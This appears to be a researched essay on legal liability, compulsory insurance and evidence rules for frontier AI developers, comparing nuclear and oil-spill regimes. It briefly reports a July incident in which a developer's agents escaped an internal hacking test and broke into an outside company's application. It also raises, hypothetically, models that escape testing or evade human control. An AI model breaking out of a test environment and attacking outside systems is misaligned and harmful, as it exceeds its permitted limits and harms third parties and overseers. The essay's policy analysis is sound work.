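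Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

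The bill would make a case like July's easier to bring. OpenAI clearly knew that its agents could hack, since it was measuring their ability to do so, and nobody would have to prove that it intended an attack. But liability would still depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so the bill is closer to negligence than to what Ohm recommended.

In mid-September, another group of senators was considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This standard also depends on what is reasonable, but an official could ask for proof before anyone was hurt. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin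 Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In the House, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act on 7 October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, while much of the good it does goes to other people. Suppose a health chatbot earns its developer $50 million a year. Its users gain $200 million a year beyond what they pay, but even with reasonable care its mistakes cause $100 million of harm. Society is $150 million a year better off with the chatbot. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $50 million a year and shut it down.

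Weil argues that if AI is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm through higher prices. This argument holds only if developers can charge for most of the benefit, which they can't in this example. His better reply, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that help outsiders. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would solve the problem. A developer with a large grant would still have a reason to make its chatbot refuse questions about safe doses of a medicine, because each answer could lead to a lawsuit and the grant would be the same whether or not the chatbot answered.

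This objection is strong for released models. The institute's bill partly avoids it by excluding smaller harms, but it counts deaths over a whole year and does not subtract the lives a model saves. A medical chatbot with millions of users could contribute to 100 deaths and prevent thousands. The objection is much weaker for internal testing, since outsiders gain little when a developer lets a hacking test reach the internet.

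### Misuse and open-weight models

A general rule of strict liability would also make developers pay for harm they did little to cause. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay just because it had released a model that teaches well. He says the same about a developer that gives its model to a university, which carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient.

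Supporters can limit the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw. Attacking a power grid without human help might qualify, but finding flaws in complicated software is useful to attackers and defenders alike. A judge would have to decide whether releasing the model was justified despite the danger, much as in a negligence case. Under the institute's bill, liability depends mostly on the size of the harm instead. This is easier to apply, but it might still make the developer of the programming teacher pay if a pupil blacked out a city.

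Objections to strict liability differ on whether it would discourage or encourage the release of open-weight models. Kahn warns that it could curtail open-source development, because a developer would be paying for uses it can't monitor or stop. That would be a loss, since independent researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety research. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability could encourage open release, because victims may never be able to prove which open model an attacker used, whereas a company that runs its own model has records of who used it. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold the choice of a riskier kind of release against the developer.

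Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily investigators can trace an attack to a model. The institute's five-year limit reduces the burden on open developers but does not make tracing easier. Its wording is also odd, because the bill makes developers liable for "all" catastrophic harm but only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm from published weights. A court might conclude that a developer is liable for less if it gives up control of a model than if it keeps it.

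### Proving what caused the harm

Strict liability removes one of the hardest steps in a negligence case, which is proving that better testing or monitoring would have prevented the harm. The plaintiff must still show that the model caused the harm. Strict liability would greatly help plaintiffs in a case like the July break-in, where the developer accepts that its agents were responsible.

Strict liability helps less when it is unclear whether the model caused the harm, as may be the case in some of the chatbot suicides. Clear carelessness can now make up for weak evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan suggests that if carelessness no longer mattered, judges might examine causation more strictly and dismiss cases that would have reached a jury. He calls this speculative, and a legislature could prevent it by keeping negligence claims available alongside strict liability, as the institute's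 bill does.

Ramakrishnan allows for a narrow form of strict liability for obvious malfunctions, but he prefers to keep his malfunction rule within negligence. This is partly because a developer that might be unable to pay damages has more reason to be careful if having taken care is a defense.

### Developers moving into their customers' business

Kahn also suggests that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' markets. If OpenAI had to pay whenever a hospital's use of its model caused a disaster, it might prefer to sell the medical service itself. It could then control how people used the model and keep the profits that went with the risk. Small companies that build services on other developers' models would be the most exposed to this competition.

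A developer has less drastic options, such as charging more for risky uses or refusing customers who remove its safeguards. The institute's bill would allow these but forbid the most direct alternative, a contract in which the customer agrees to cover the developer's losses. The ban protects small businesses from taking on risks they can't assess, but it also gives a developer another reason to stop supplying them. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by letting a developer recover some of its losses from a large customer whose carelessness contributed to the disaster, while keeping the ban for small customers.

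## Insolvency, insurance and liability caps

Shavell's model showed that a company has too little reason to be careful if it could do more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and even one worth billions of dollars can be judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares the possible scale of an AI disaster with that of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion.

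### How a shortage of assets changes the decision

The developer in the negligence example ought to spend $20 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.2%. If it has at least $10 billion in assets, it will do so under either negligence or strict liability.

Now suppose the developer has only $5 billion, which is the most it can lose. Under strict liability, going without the safeguard means a 0.5% chance of losing $5 billion, which costs it $25 million on average. With the safeguard, it spends $20 million and still has a 0.2% chance of losing everything, which costs another $10 million on average. The total is $30 million, so it skips the safeguard.

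Under negligence, a developer that buys the safeguard avoids liability, so its only cost is the $20 million. Because that is less than $25 million, it buys the safeguard.

| Developer's assets | Rule | Cost with the safeguard | Cost without it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Strict liability | $40 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | Negligence | $20 million | $50 million | Yes |
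| $5 billion | Strict liability | $30 million | $25 million | No |
| $5 billion | Negligence | $20 million | $25 million | Yes |
| $3 billion | Strict liability | $26 million | $15 million | No |
| $3 billion | Negligence | $20 million | $15 million | No |

With $3 billion in assets, the developer skips the safeguard under both rules. In this example, strict liability no longer gives the developer enough reason to take the safeguard when its assets fall below about $6.7 billion, and the same happens under negligence below $4 billion. Between those figures, negligence protects the public better, which is part of why Ramakrishnan prefers it.

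This advantage assumes that courts can tell when a developer has been careless. If the developer with $5 billion thinks a court would miss its carelessness a quarter of the time, it expects going without the safeguard to cost only $18.75 million on average, so it skips the safeguard. Negligence liability gives this developer a financial reason to adopt the safeguard only if courts would catch its carelessness more than 80% of the time. Courts would find that rate hard to reach because the developer holds most of the evidence.

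Economists have found a small effect in the other direction. When a company close to bankruptcy spends money on care, it is partly spending money that its victims would otherwise collect, so the care costs the company less. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this effect matters little for rare disasters. In the example, it makes the safeguard only $40,000 cheaper, because there is a 0.2% chance that the developer would have lost the $20 million anyway.

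Compulsory insurance can correct the larger problem. If the law made the developer insure against the whole $10 billion loss, an insurer aiming only to break even would charge $50 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The developer would spend $20 million on the safeguard to save $30 million in premiums, however few assets it had. But the insurer must be able to check that the safeguard exists and works.

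Some evidence for this comes from the oil industry. Judson Boomhower (2019), whose work Trout cites, studied a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to avoid liability through bankruptcy. Small producers did much less environmental damage afterwards, and also produced less. The requirement made little difference to the largest companies, which could already pay for the damage they caused.

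### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

In the 1950s American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors, because one accident could ruin them and private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million. Congress has since replaced nearly all the government's share with money from the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last updated in 2025, gives the current amounts:

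| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
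| Anything above that | Nobody automatically; Congress decides whether to help | Not specified |

The first layer is ordinary insurance that each reactor owner must buy before any accident. It cost an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. A single pool of insurance companies sells all of it. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer in the pool knows it won't also face claims from nearby homeowners under its other policies.

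Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident does more than $500 million of damage. Each then owes the same amount per reactor, regardless of who caused the accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so collecting the full sum, at about $2.3 billion a year, would take more than six years. If victims are likely to need more than 15% of the money, a federal court has to approve a plan for whom to pay first.

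These layers add up to a little over $16 billion, which is also the cap. Victims cannot collect damages above the cap from the owner, even if the owner was reckless. Congress has adopted the goal of "full and prompt compensation" and committed itself to considering further relief, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) overstates what the law promises when it describes the government as a third layer of insurance.

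### Channelling

Dozens of companies help build a reactor, and any of them might contribute to an accident. Without a special rule, the company that made the valves would need its own insurance against a meltdown, and victims would have to work out which companies to sue. Most countries with nuclear power solve this by channelling, which places all liability on the operator, so victims can sue only the operator even if a faulty valve caused the accident.

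The American version leaves suppliers legally liable, but the operator's insurance covers them too. The result is similar, because all the insurance money is in one place and the valve maker doesn't need a separate policy. But the valve maker has less to lose from making bad valves. An operator can reduce this problem by inspecting the valves or, where the law allows, by signing a contract that makes the supplier pay for defects.

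Trout (2024) would channel liability for AI disasters to developers, arguing that they can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. This is convincing for internal testing. In July, OpenAI chose the models, the test environment and the safeguards, while Modal, whose customer's application the agents took over, could do much less to stop them. The argument is less convincing for released models, because a business that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model may be best placed to prevent a disaster, yet would owe the victims nothing under full channelling.

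### What Price-Anderson has paid, and whether it is a subsidy

The largest American test of nuclear liability insurance was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when part of a reactor's core melted. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and the families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

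The insurers paid about $71 million in all. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), divides this into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses. Expenses were about 69 cents per dollar of compensation, somewhat better than the dollar or more that Shavell cites for liability claims in general. The first layer of insurance covered all of this, so other reactor owners paid nothing. Cleaning up the plant cost another $973 million, which liability insurance didn't cover. The Commission now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for such cleanups.

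No nuclear accident in the United States has drawn on the upper layers of coverage in the American nuclear liability scheme. The Fukushima disaster caused more than $200 billion of damage, and the American scheme would have covered about 8% of that.

According to an EBSCO reference article, critics call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy to the nuclear industry because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues reply that the act has cost the public almost nothing. The government's promise to pay shrank as the industry's pool grew, and for large operating reactors it effectively ended in November 1982, when the 80th reactor received its licence. Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has earned the government a modest profit.

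This reply shows that taxpayers haven't yet paid, but the critics object to a risk that owners don't pay for, which exists even in years without an accident. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of a $200 billion accident. About $184 billion of the damage would be above the cap, so an owner who had to insure it would pay at least $1.84 million more a year for each reactor. A typical single-reactor site pays $1.1 million for its first layer of insurance. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of an accident, which nobody can measure well. If it were 1 in 10 million, the owner would save only $18,400 a year.

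A cap also affects a company's decisions the way a shortage of assets does. If Congress capped a developer's liability at $3 billion, a developer worth $100 billion would skip the $20 million safeguard, just as the poorest developer in the table does. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, such as the Commission's inspections and the risk of losing a very expensive power station in an accident. Frontier developers have no comparable inspectors, and they don't lose a model when it attacks someone.

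### Deepwater Horizon

A company can end up paying more than its liability cap. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made offshore operators liable for the full cost of cleaning up, but capped their liability for damages at $75 million. By 2018 BP put its total bill at about $65 billion, including the clean-up, compensation and penalties.

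The cap had large exceptions. It didn't apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, and it didn't limit fines or claims under state law. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, but BP had already waived the cap in 2010, under intense political pressure and after agreeing to set aside $20 billion for claims.

BP could afford this because it was one of the world's largest companies, and it raised money by selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets. If a small company had owned the well, the same exceptions would have removed the cap, but the victims could have collected only what the company had. Price-Anderson, by contrast, has a firm cap but also provides funds to pay claims. People harmed by a company with $3 billion in assets would be better off with a guaranteed $16 billion than with a right to unlimited damages.

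For AI, this suggests combining the two approaches. A developer that caused a disaster through gross negligence could lose its liability cap, as under the Oil Pollution Act, while victims could still claim from a guaranteed fund. The risk of losing the cap would give the richest developers a reason to be careful, and the fund would compensate people harmed by the others.

### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

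No frontier developer could have bought $10 billion of liability cover in 2026. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper that Fathom sponsored. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that build frontier models. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover.

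Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds to cover its own risks. A captive can ensure that some money is available after an accident. But unless it buys cover from other insurers, it adds nothing to what the company already owns, so it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem.

Insurers wrote most existing business policies before generative AI became common, so the policies don't mention it and may cover losses from it by accident. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues, a group led by an AI insurer and including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that silent coverage makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers can't charge for a risk they haven't noticed, and a business that uses AI may not find out whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

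Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. More than 60 of them applied to American state regulators in 2026 to exclude AI from standard policies, and by April the regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. On 10 July, the company that writes much of the industry's standard wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

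Existing policy wording leaves it unclear whether Hugging Face's own insurance would cover the incident. Most cyber policies cover an intrusion by an unauthorised person, or malicious code that a person deployed. An agent acting without human direction during a test doesn't clearly fit either description, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. Hugging Face has not publicly disclosed an insurance claim.

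A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re pays when a customer's model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers losses from errors such as invented answers, up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, but only to customers whose agents pass an outside audit and further tests every three months. That condition could improve safety directly, since a business that wants the cover has to fix what the testers find.

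The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Insurance policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about everyday losses, such as the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Their optimism is harder to justify for the largest risks. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas a fire insurer can rely on its customers' buildings not all burning down on the same day.

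Developers also use contracts to limit their liability to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't bind people who never agreed to those terms, so most outsiders whose systems OpenAI's agents attack can still sue for the full amount.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can make a company more careless because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance can also make a company more careful if the insurer inspects its work, charges less for good precautions or refuses coverage when precautions are poor. Trout sets out when the second effect is likely to be larger. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from an insurance requirement but did not fund the research.

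The first condition for insurance to make a company more careful is that something is already making it less careful than it should be. If liability alone gave the company the right incentive, insurance could only weaken that incentive. Frontier AI easily meets this condition. Developers can't pay for the worst disasters, they are racing each other for customers, and they may hope for a government bailout. Trout adds that the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Safety research is also worth less to the developer that pays for it than to the industry as a whole, because rivals can use the results.

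An insurer can fix this last problem if it covers most of the industry. Trout's post for the Institute for Law & AI draws an analogy with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves on claims from every house. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety for this reason in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

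Trout also finds that insurance can help more when accidents hurt outsiders, who, unlike customers, can't respond by no longer buying the product. Trout's examples, published before the July break-in, include a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Internal testing therefore looks like a good candidate for regulation by insurance.

The conditions on the insurers' side are harder to meet. Insurers can reward care with lower premiums only if they can see how careful each developer is. In a June 2026 analysis cited by CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers couldn't properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers had restricted access to the most dangerous ones. Past claims are also a poor guide when the models change every few months. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums on regular tests of the AI system instead, as some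 cyber insurers do with simulated attacks.

Competition between insurers can also undermine safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers had mostly failed as private regulators. The insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked shallow questions about security, and often reimbursed ransom payments, which helped fund more attacks. Like lenient auditors, lenient insurers can do well for many years if disasters are rare.

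Trout proposes a legal requirement that would lead the major developers to form one specialised insurer, which would cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers. The law would forbid a developer from using its own captive insurer instead. With a single insurer, a developer that disliked the safety conditions couldn't go elsewhere. Trout thinks a broader requirement that let developers buy any policy from any insurer would work less well, and doesn't expect developers to form the single insurer without government intervention.

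Trout also prefers to combine this insurance with strict liability. Under negligence, insurers can save money by helping a customer avoid blame, for instance through superficial compliance or by keeping damaging information out of court. Those tactics save less under strict liability, so the insurer has more reason to prevent the accident. This has to be weighed against the advantage of negligence for developers with few assets, but that advantage would disappear if insurance covered the whole loss.

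Frontier AI has problems that insurance can fix, but no adequate insurance market exists yet. With a single mutual insurer, the largest developers could set conditions that new competitors would struggle to meet. A regulator would need to review those conditions and hear appeals from companies the mutual turned away.

### Making developers insure

The AI Frontiers essay that argued against letting developers choose their own auditors proposed compulsory insurance instead. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

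It is hard to decide how much insurance to require. A law that required $10 billion of cover when insurers would sell only $300 million would in effect ban frontier development, but a $300 million requirement would do little about the worst disasters. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this problem by requiring reactor owners to buy as much insurance as the market will sell and then adding money from the industry as a whole.

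Investors could provide some of the missing cover through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make these bonds a condition of a licence. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage. Because the money is there from the start, victims wouldn't depend on the developer's solvency. But investors expect high returns for this kind of risk, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Trout and colleagues note that pricing the bond would still require someone to assess the developer.

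CSIS objects that nuclear insurance is a poor model for AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This objection is strong for released models but weaker for internal testing, which a few known companies carry out and which an insurer could inspect much as it would a power station.

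### Making developers insure one another

Friedman would instead require frontier developers to cover any damage that another frontier developer causes but can't pay for. States already do something similar with insurance companies. When one fails, the others help pay its customers.

Friedman's scheme could improve safety in the case of the developer with $5 billion in assets. Under strict liability, the developer didn't buy the safeguard because doing so would have left it $5 million worse off. Under Friedman's scheme, its competitors would owe the other $5 billion after a disaster. The safeguard would cut their expected payments from $25 million to $10 million, saving them $15 million. They could give the developer a little over $5 million to buy the safeguard and still be almost $10 million better off.

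In practice, developers would have to know that a safeguard was missing, and each would prefer that the others pay for it. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements, share tools and create mutual insurers, and would exempt such cooperation from competition law if necessary. Rivals that guard their methods closely might find this difficult, but they would have a stronger reason to try than they do now, because a competitor's mistake could cost them billions of dollars.

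Moral hazard is limited in the simplest version of the scheme, because the developer at fault has to spend everything it has before the others pay anything, so it has no less to lose than it does today. Friedman worries that this requirement could destroy a company whose safety work the world needs, and considers letting the others pay sooner, perhaps as a loan to the company.

The scheme would divide the bill according to how risky each developer was, which Friedman suggests estimating from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure how much a developer does. A company that doubled its spending on monitoring would owe the same share as before, so the formula would give developers a reason to do less work but not to work more carefully. Results from independent tests would be a better basis, if the tests were good enough.

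Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable. It also can't cover a disaster that costs more than the whole industry can pay.

### A government backstop

Some proposals would therefore have the government pay for the largest losses. Trout would require developers of the most powerful models to buy this protection from the government, at a price based on their risk. The developer with $5 billion would then pay the full $50 million or $20 million premium, and no private insurer would have to provide $10 billion. But officials would need to estimate the risk, and might find it politically easier to charge too little.

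CSIS prefers to follow the Price-Anderson model, in which private insurance pays first, then the industry, and the federal government helps only above that. Trout and colleagues suggest the government could ask for security measures and disclosure in return for its help. They think it might also share summary results from its classified model tests, which private insurers could not produce themselves.

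The strongest argument for arranging this in advance is what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers hadn't priced in terrorism on that scale, and many quickly stopped covering it. Airlines and builders that needed insurance to satisfy their lenders had to stop work until the government stepped in. In 2002 Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. The backstop doesn't charge insurers beforehand, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this has made insurers less careful. If Congress waited for an AI disaster, it would probably write the law in a similar hurry.

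There are also good reasons for caution. CSIS recommends collecting data on AI incidents before setting the amounts, because nobody yet knows which losses private insurers can't cover. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) asks what would justify using public money to support private AI risks when the public benefit is less clear than a vaccine's. One possible answer is that the government will probably have to help victims of a major disaster anyway, so it may as well charge developers in advance.

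The law would also have to define which events trigger payment. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, and the dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until January 2024. An AI backstop could lead to similar disputes over whether a model had failed or a criminal had misused it. Congress could avoid many of them by basing payment on total damage and naming an official to certify the amount. It would also have to decide whether foreign victims could claim, since an agent that escapes from a test in California could cause damage in Australia.

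## How safety rules and lawsuits affect each other

Insurers, auditors and regulators depend on developers to study their models and write down what they find, but lawsuits give developers a reason not to. If a developer's study finds that its agents can escape from a test, and one later escapes and harms someone, the victim can use the study to help show what caused the harm and that the developer knew about the danger. A jury may then add punitive damages to ordinary compensation.

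General Motors tried hard to avoid creating such evidence. In 2014 it recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. A 2008 company presentation had told employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

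### Whether it pays to study a danger

Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse in AI than elsewhere. Any company may fear that bad test results will put off customers, but regulators can order car and chemical makers to test their products anyway. Frontier developers in the United States face much weaker pressure to test, even though the public relies on them to discover the least understood dangers, such as models that evade human control.

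Kierans and colleagues argue instead that good records protect a careful developer. American courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. For example, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests having a plan to halt work on a generative AI system that poses an unacceptable risk. A developer that can show a jury it had such a plan and followed it has some evidence that it took reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough governance records can reduce a nuclear company's liability. They go too far in saying that a developer without a halting plan would be liable for any damage that followed, because the standard is only evidence and the victim would still have to prove causation.

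Which side is right depends largely on what the developer would do with the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's agents will escape and do $200 million of damage, an expected harm of $20 million. A $1 million study would show how to prevent this, and the repair would cost $10 million. The public would want the developer to pay for both. But suppose that under a negligence rule, there is only a 20% chance that a jury would blame a developer that never investigated. Skipping the study would then cost the developer $4 million on average, less than the $11 million for the study and repair, so it wouldn't commission the study. Doing the study but skipping the repair would leave it worse off, because a jury that saw the study would probably find the developer careless.

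If the repair cost only $2 million, the developer would do the study and make the repair, and its records would protect it as Kierans and colleagues expect. It would also pay for the $10 million repair if a jury were more than 55% likely to blame it for not doing the study.

Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm its model causes, whether or not it should have looked for the hazard. If victims could always prove that the model caused the harm, not looking would cost the developer the full $20 million, so it would pay for the study and the repair. Strict liability therefore suits cases like the July break-in, where causation is clear. But if victims could prove causation only 40% of the time, as may happen with chatbot suicides or attacks with downloaded models, not looking would cost $8 million, and the developer would again avoid a study that might supply the missing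 proof.

In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested strict liability for certain risks as one way to stop developers from avoiding evidence. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought strict liability might make this problem worse, because under it a developer can't answer evidence that it caused harm by showing that it took care. Evidence of carelessness would also remain a danger to the developer, since juries could still award punitive damages.

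### Keeping safety work out of court

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by barring plaintiffs from using some kinds of safety work in lawsuits, as Congress did with the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes. The board's rules still let victims' families use its investigators' factual reports and question the investigators about what they saw, but not about their opinions. The families can therefore use the measurements but have to pay experts to explain the crash again.

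A similar rule for AI could exclude an independent investigator's conclusions but leave the agents' transcripts and logs available. Excluding more would seriously disadvantage people harmed by AI, because the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage that others can examine.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407, like California's rule, stops a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. The federal rule also applies to claims that a product was defective. The plaintiff can still use a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible if the company denies it. So if OpenAI argued in federal court that nobody could run a research programme with a 30-minute limit on resolving severe alerts, the plaintiff could point out that OpenAI now runs one with that limit.

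This rule doesn't protect some of the most valuable safety work. It doesn't cover repairs made before the harm, so a change a developer makes after a near miss can become evidence if a worse accident follows. For example, a plaintiff could use the repairs OpenAI made on 5 July to show what the company knew before the intrusion. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule protects a repair but not the investigation that led to it.

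California's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. In 1974 the state's highest court reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence. This reasoning is plausible for a product with many buyers, but less so for a private test that a developer may never run again.

Companies can get broader protection by having lawyers run an investigation. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that employees' communications with their company's lawyers can be privileged, which means opponents can't demand to see them. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who told a lawyer about an open internet connection would still have to answer a plaintiff's questions about it.

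Legal privilege can make investigations worse. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told technical investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, because a court might later order the company to hand over what they wrote. As a result, victims have less evidence and the company's security staff learn less from the attack.

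Courts don't always accept these arrangements. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to disclose Mandiant's report because it found that the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the threat of lawsuits. A plaintiff could make the same argument about the work that outside advisers did for OpenAI after the July break-in.

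### Penalties for not looking

The law could punish developers that don't investigate instead of protecting those that do. Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had not hired competent independent investigators. In the example above, tripling the damages would raise the cost of ignorance under negligence from $4 million to $12 million, just above the $11 million cost of the study and the repair. After a catastrophe, he would consider making a company's officers and directors personally liable for failing to hire such investigators.

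Ramakrishnan also raises the possibility of penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. This would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety work. It would also reward the first developer to adopt a useful precaution, because rivals would face greater legal risk until they copied it.

These penalties apply only after a victim wins a lawsuit, so they do little about harms that nobody traces to a developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention a gentler option, in which the law treats investigating and documenting a risk as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan would prefer that the law require developers to investigate risks in advance, with officials or independent firms checking that they do.

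GM's record shows why the checking matters. Federal law required carmakers to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but GM reported the ignition defect far too late and paid a $35 million penalty, then the maximum.

A pending lawsuit can also make a developer less careful about its other work. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has done more damage than it can pay for but hasn't yet lost in court. It expects to go bankrupt anyway, so it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the suit is for negligence, the developer has slightly more reason to be careful, because a jury might hear about any new recklessness.

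### Approved devices and drug labels

A developer that breaks a safety law gives a plaintiff strong evidence of negligence. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that obeying the law is normally only evidence of care, so a jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Congress can change this through pre-emption, which makes federal rules replace state lawsuits. Two Supreme Court decisions about medical products show when Congress has done so.

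In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Riegel sued the manufacturer, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. A 1976 law forbids states to impose safety requirements for devices that differ from the FDA's requirements, and the Court held that an award of damages would amount to such a requirement. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's rules.

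The depth of the FDA's review mattered. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that reached the market through a shorter review, which averaged 20 hours and mainly checked that a device resembled an existing one.

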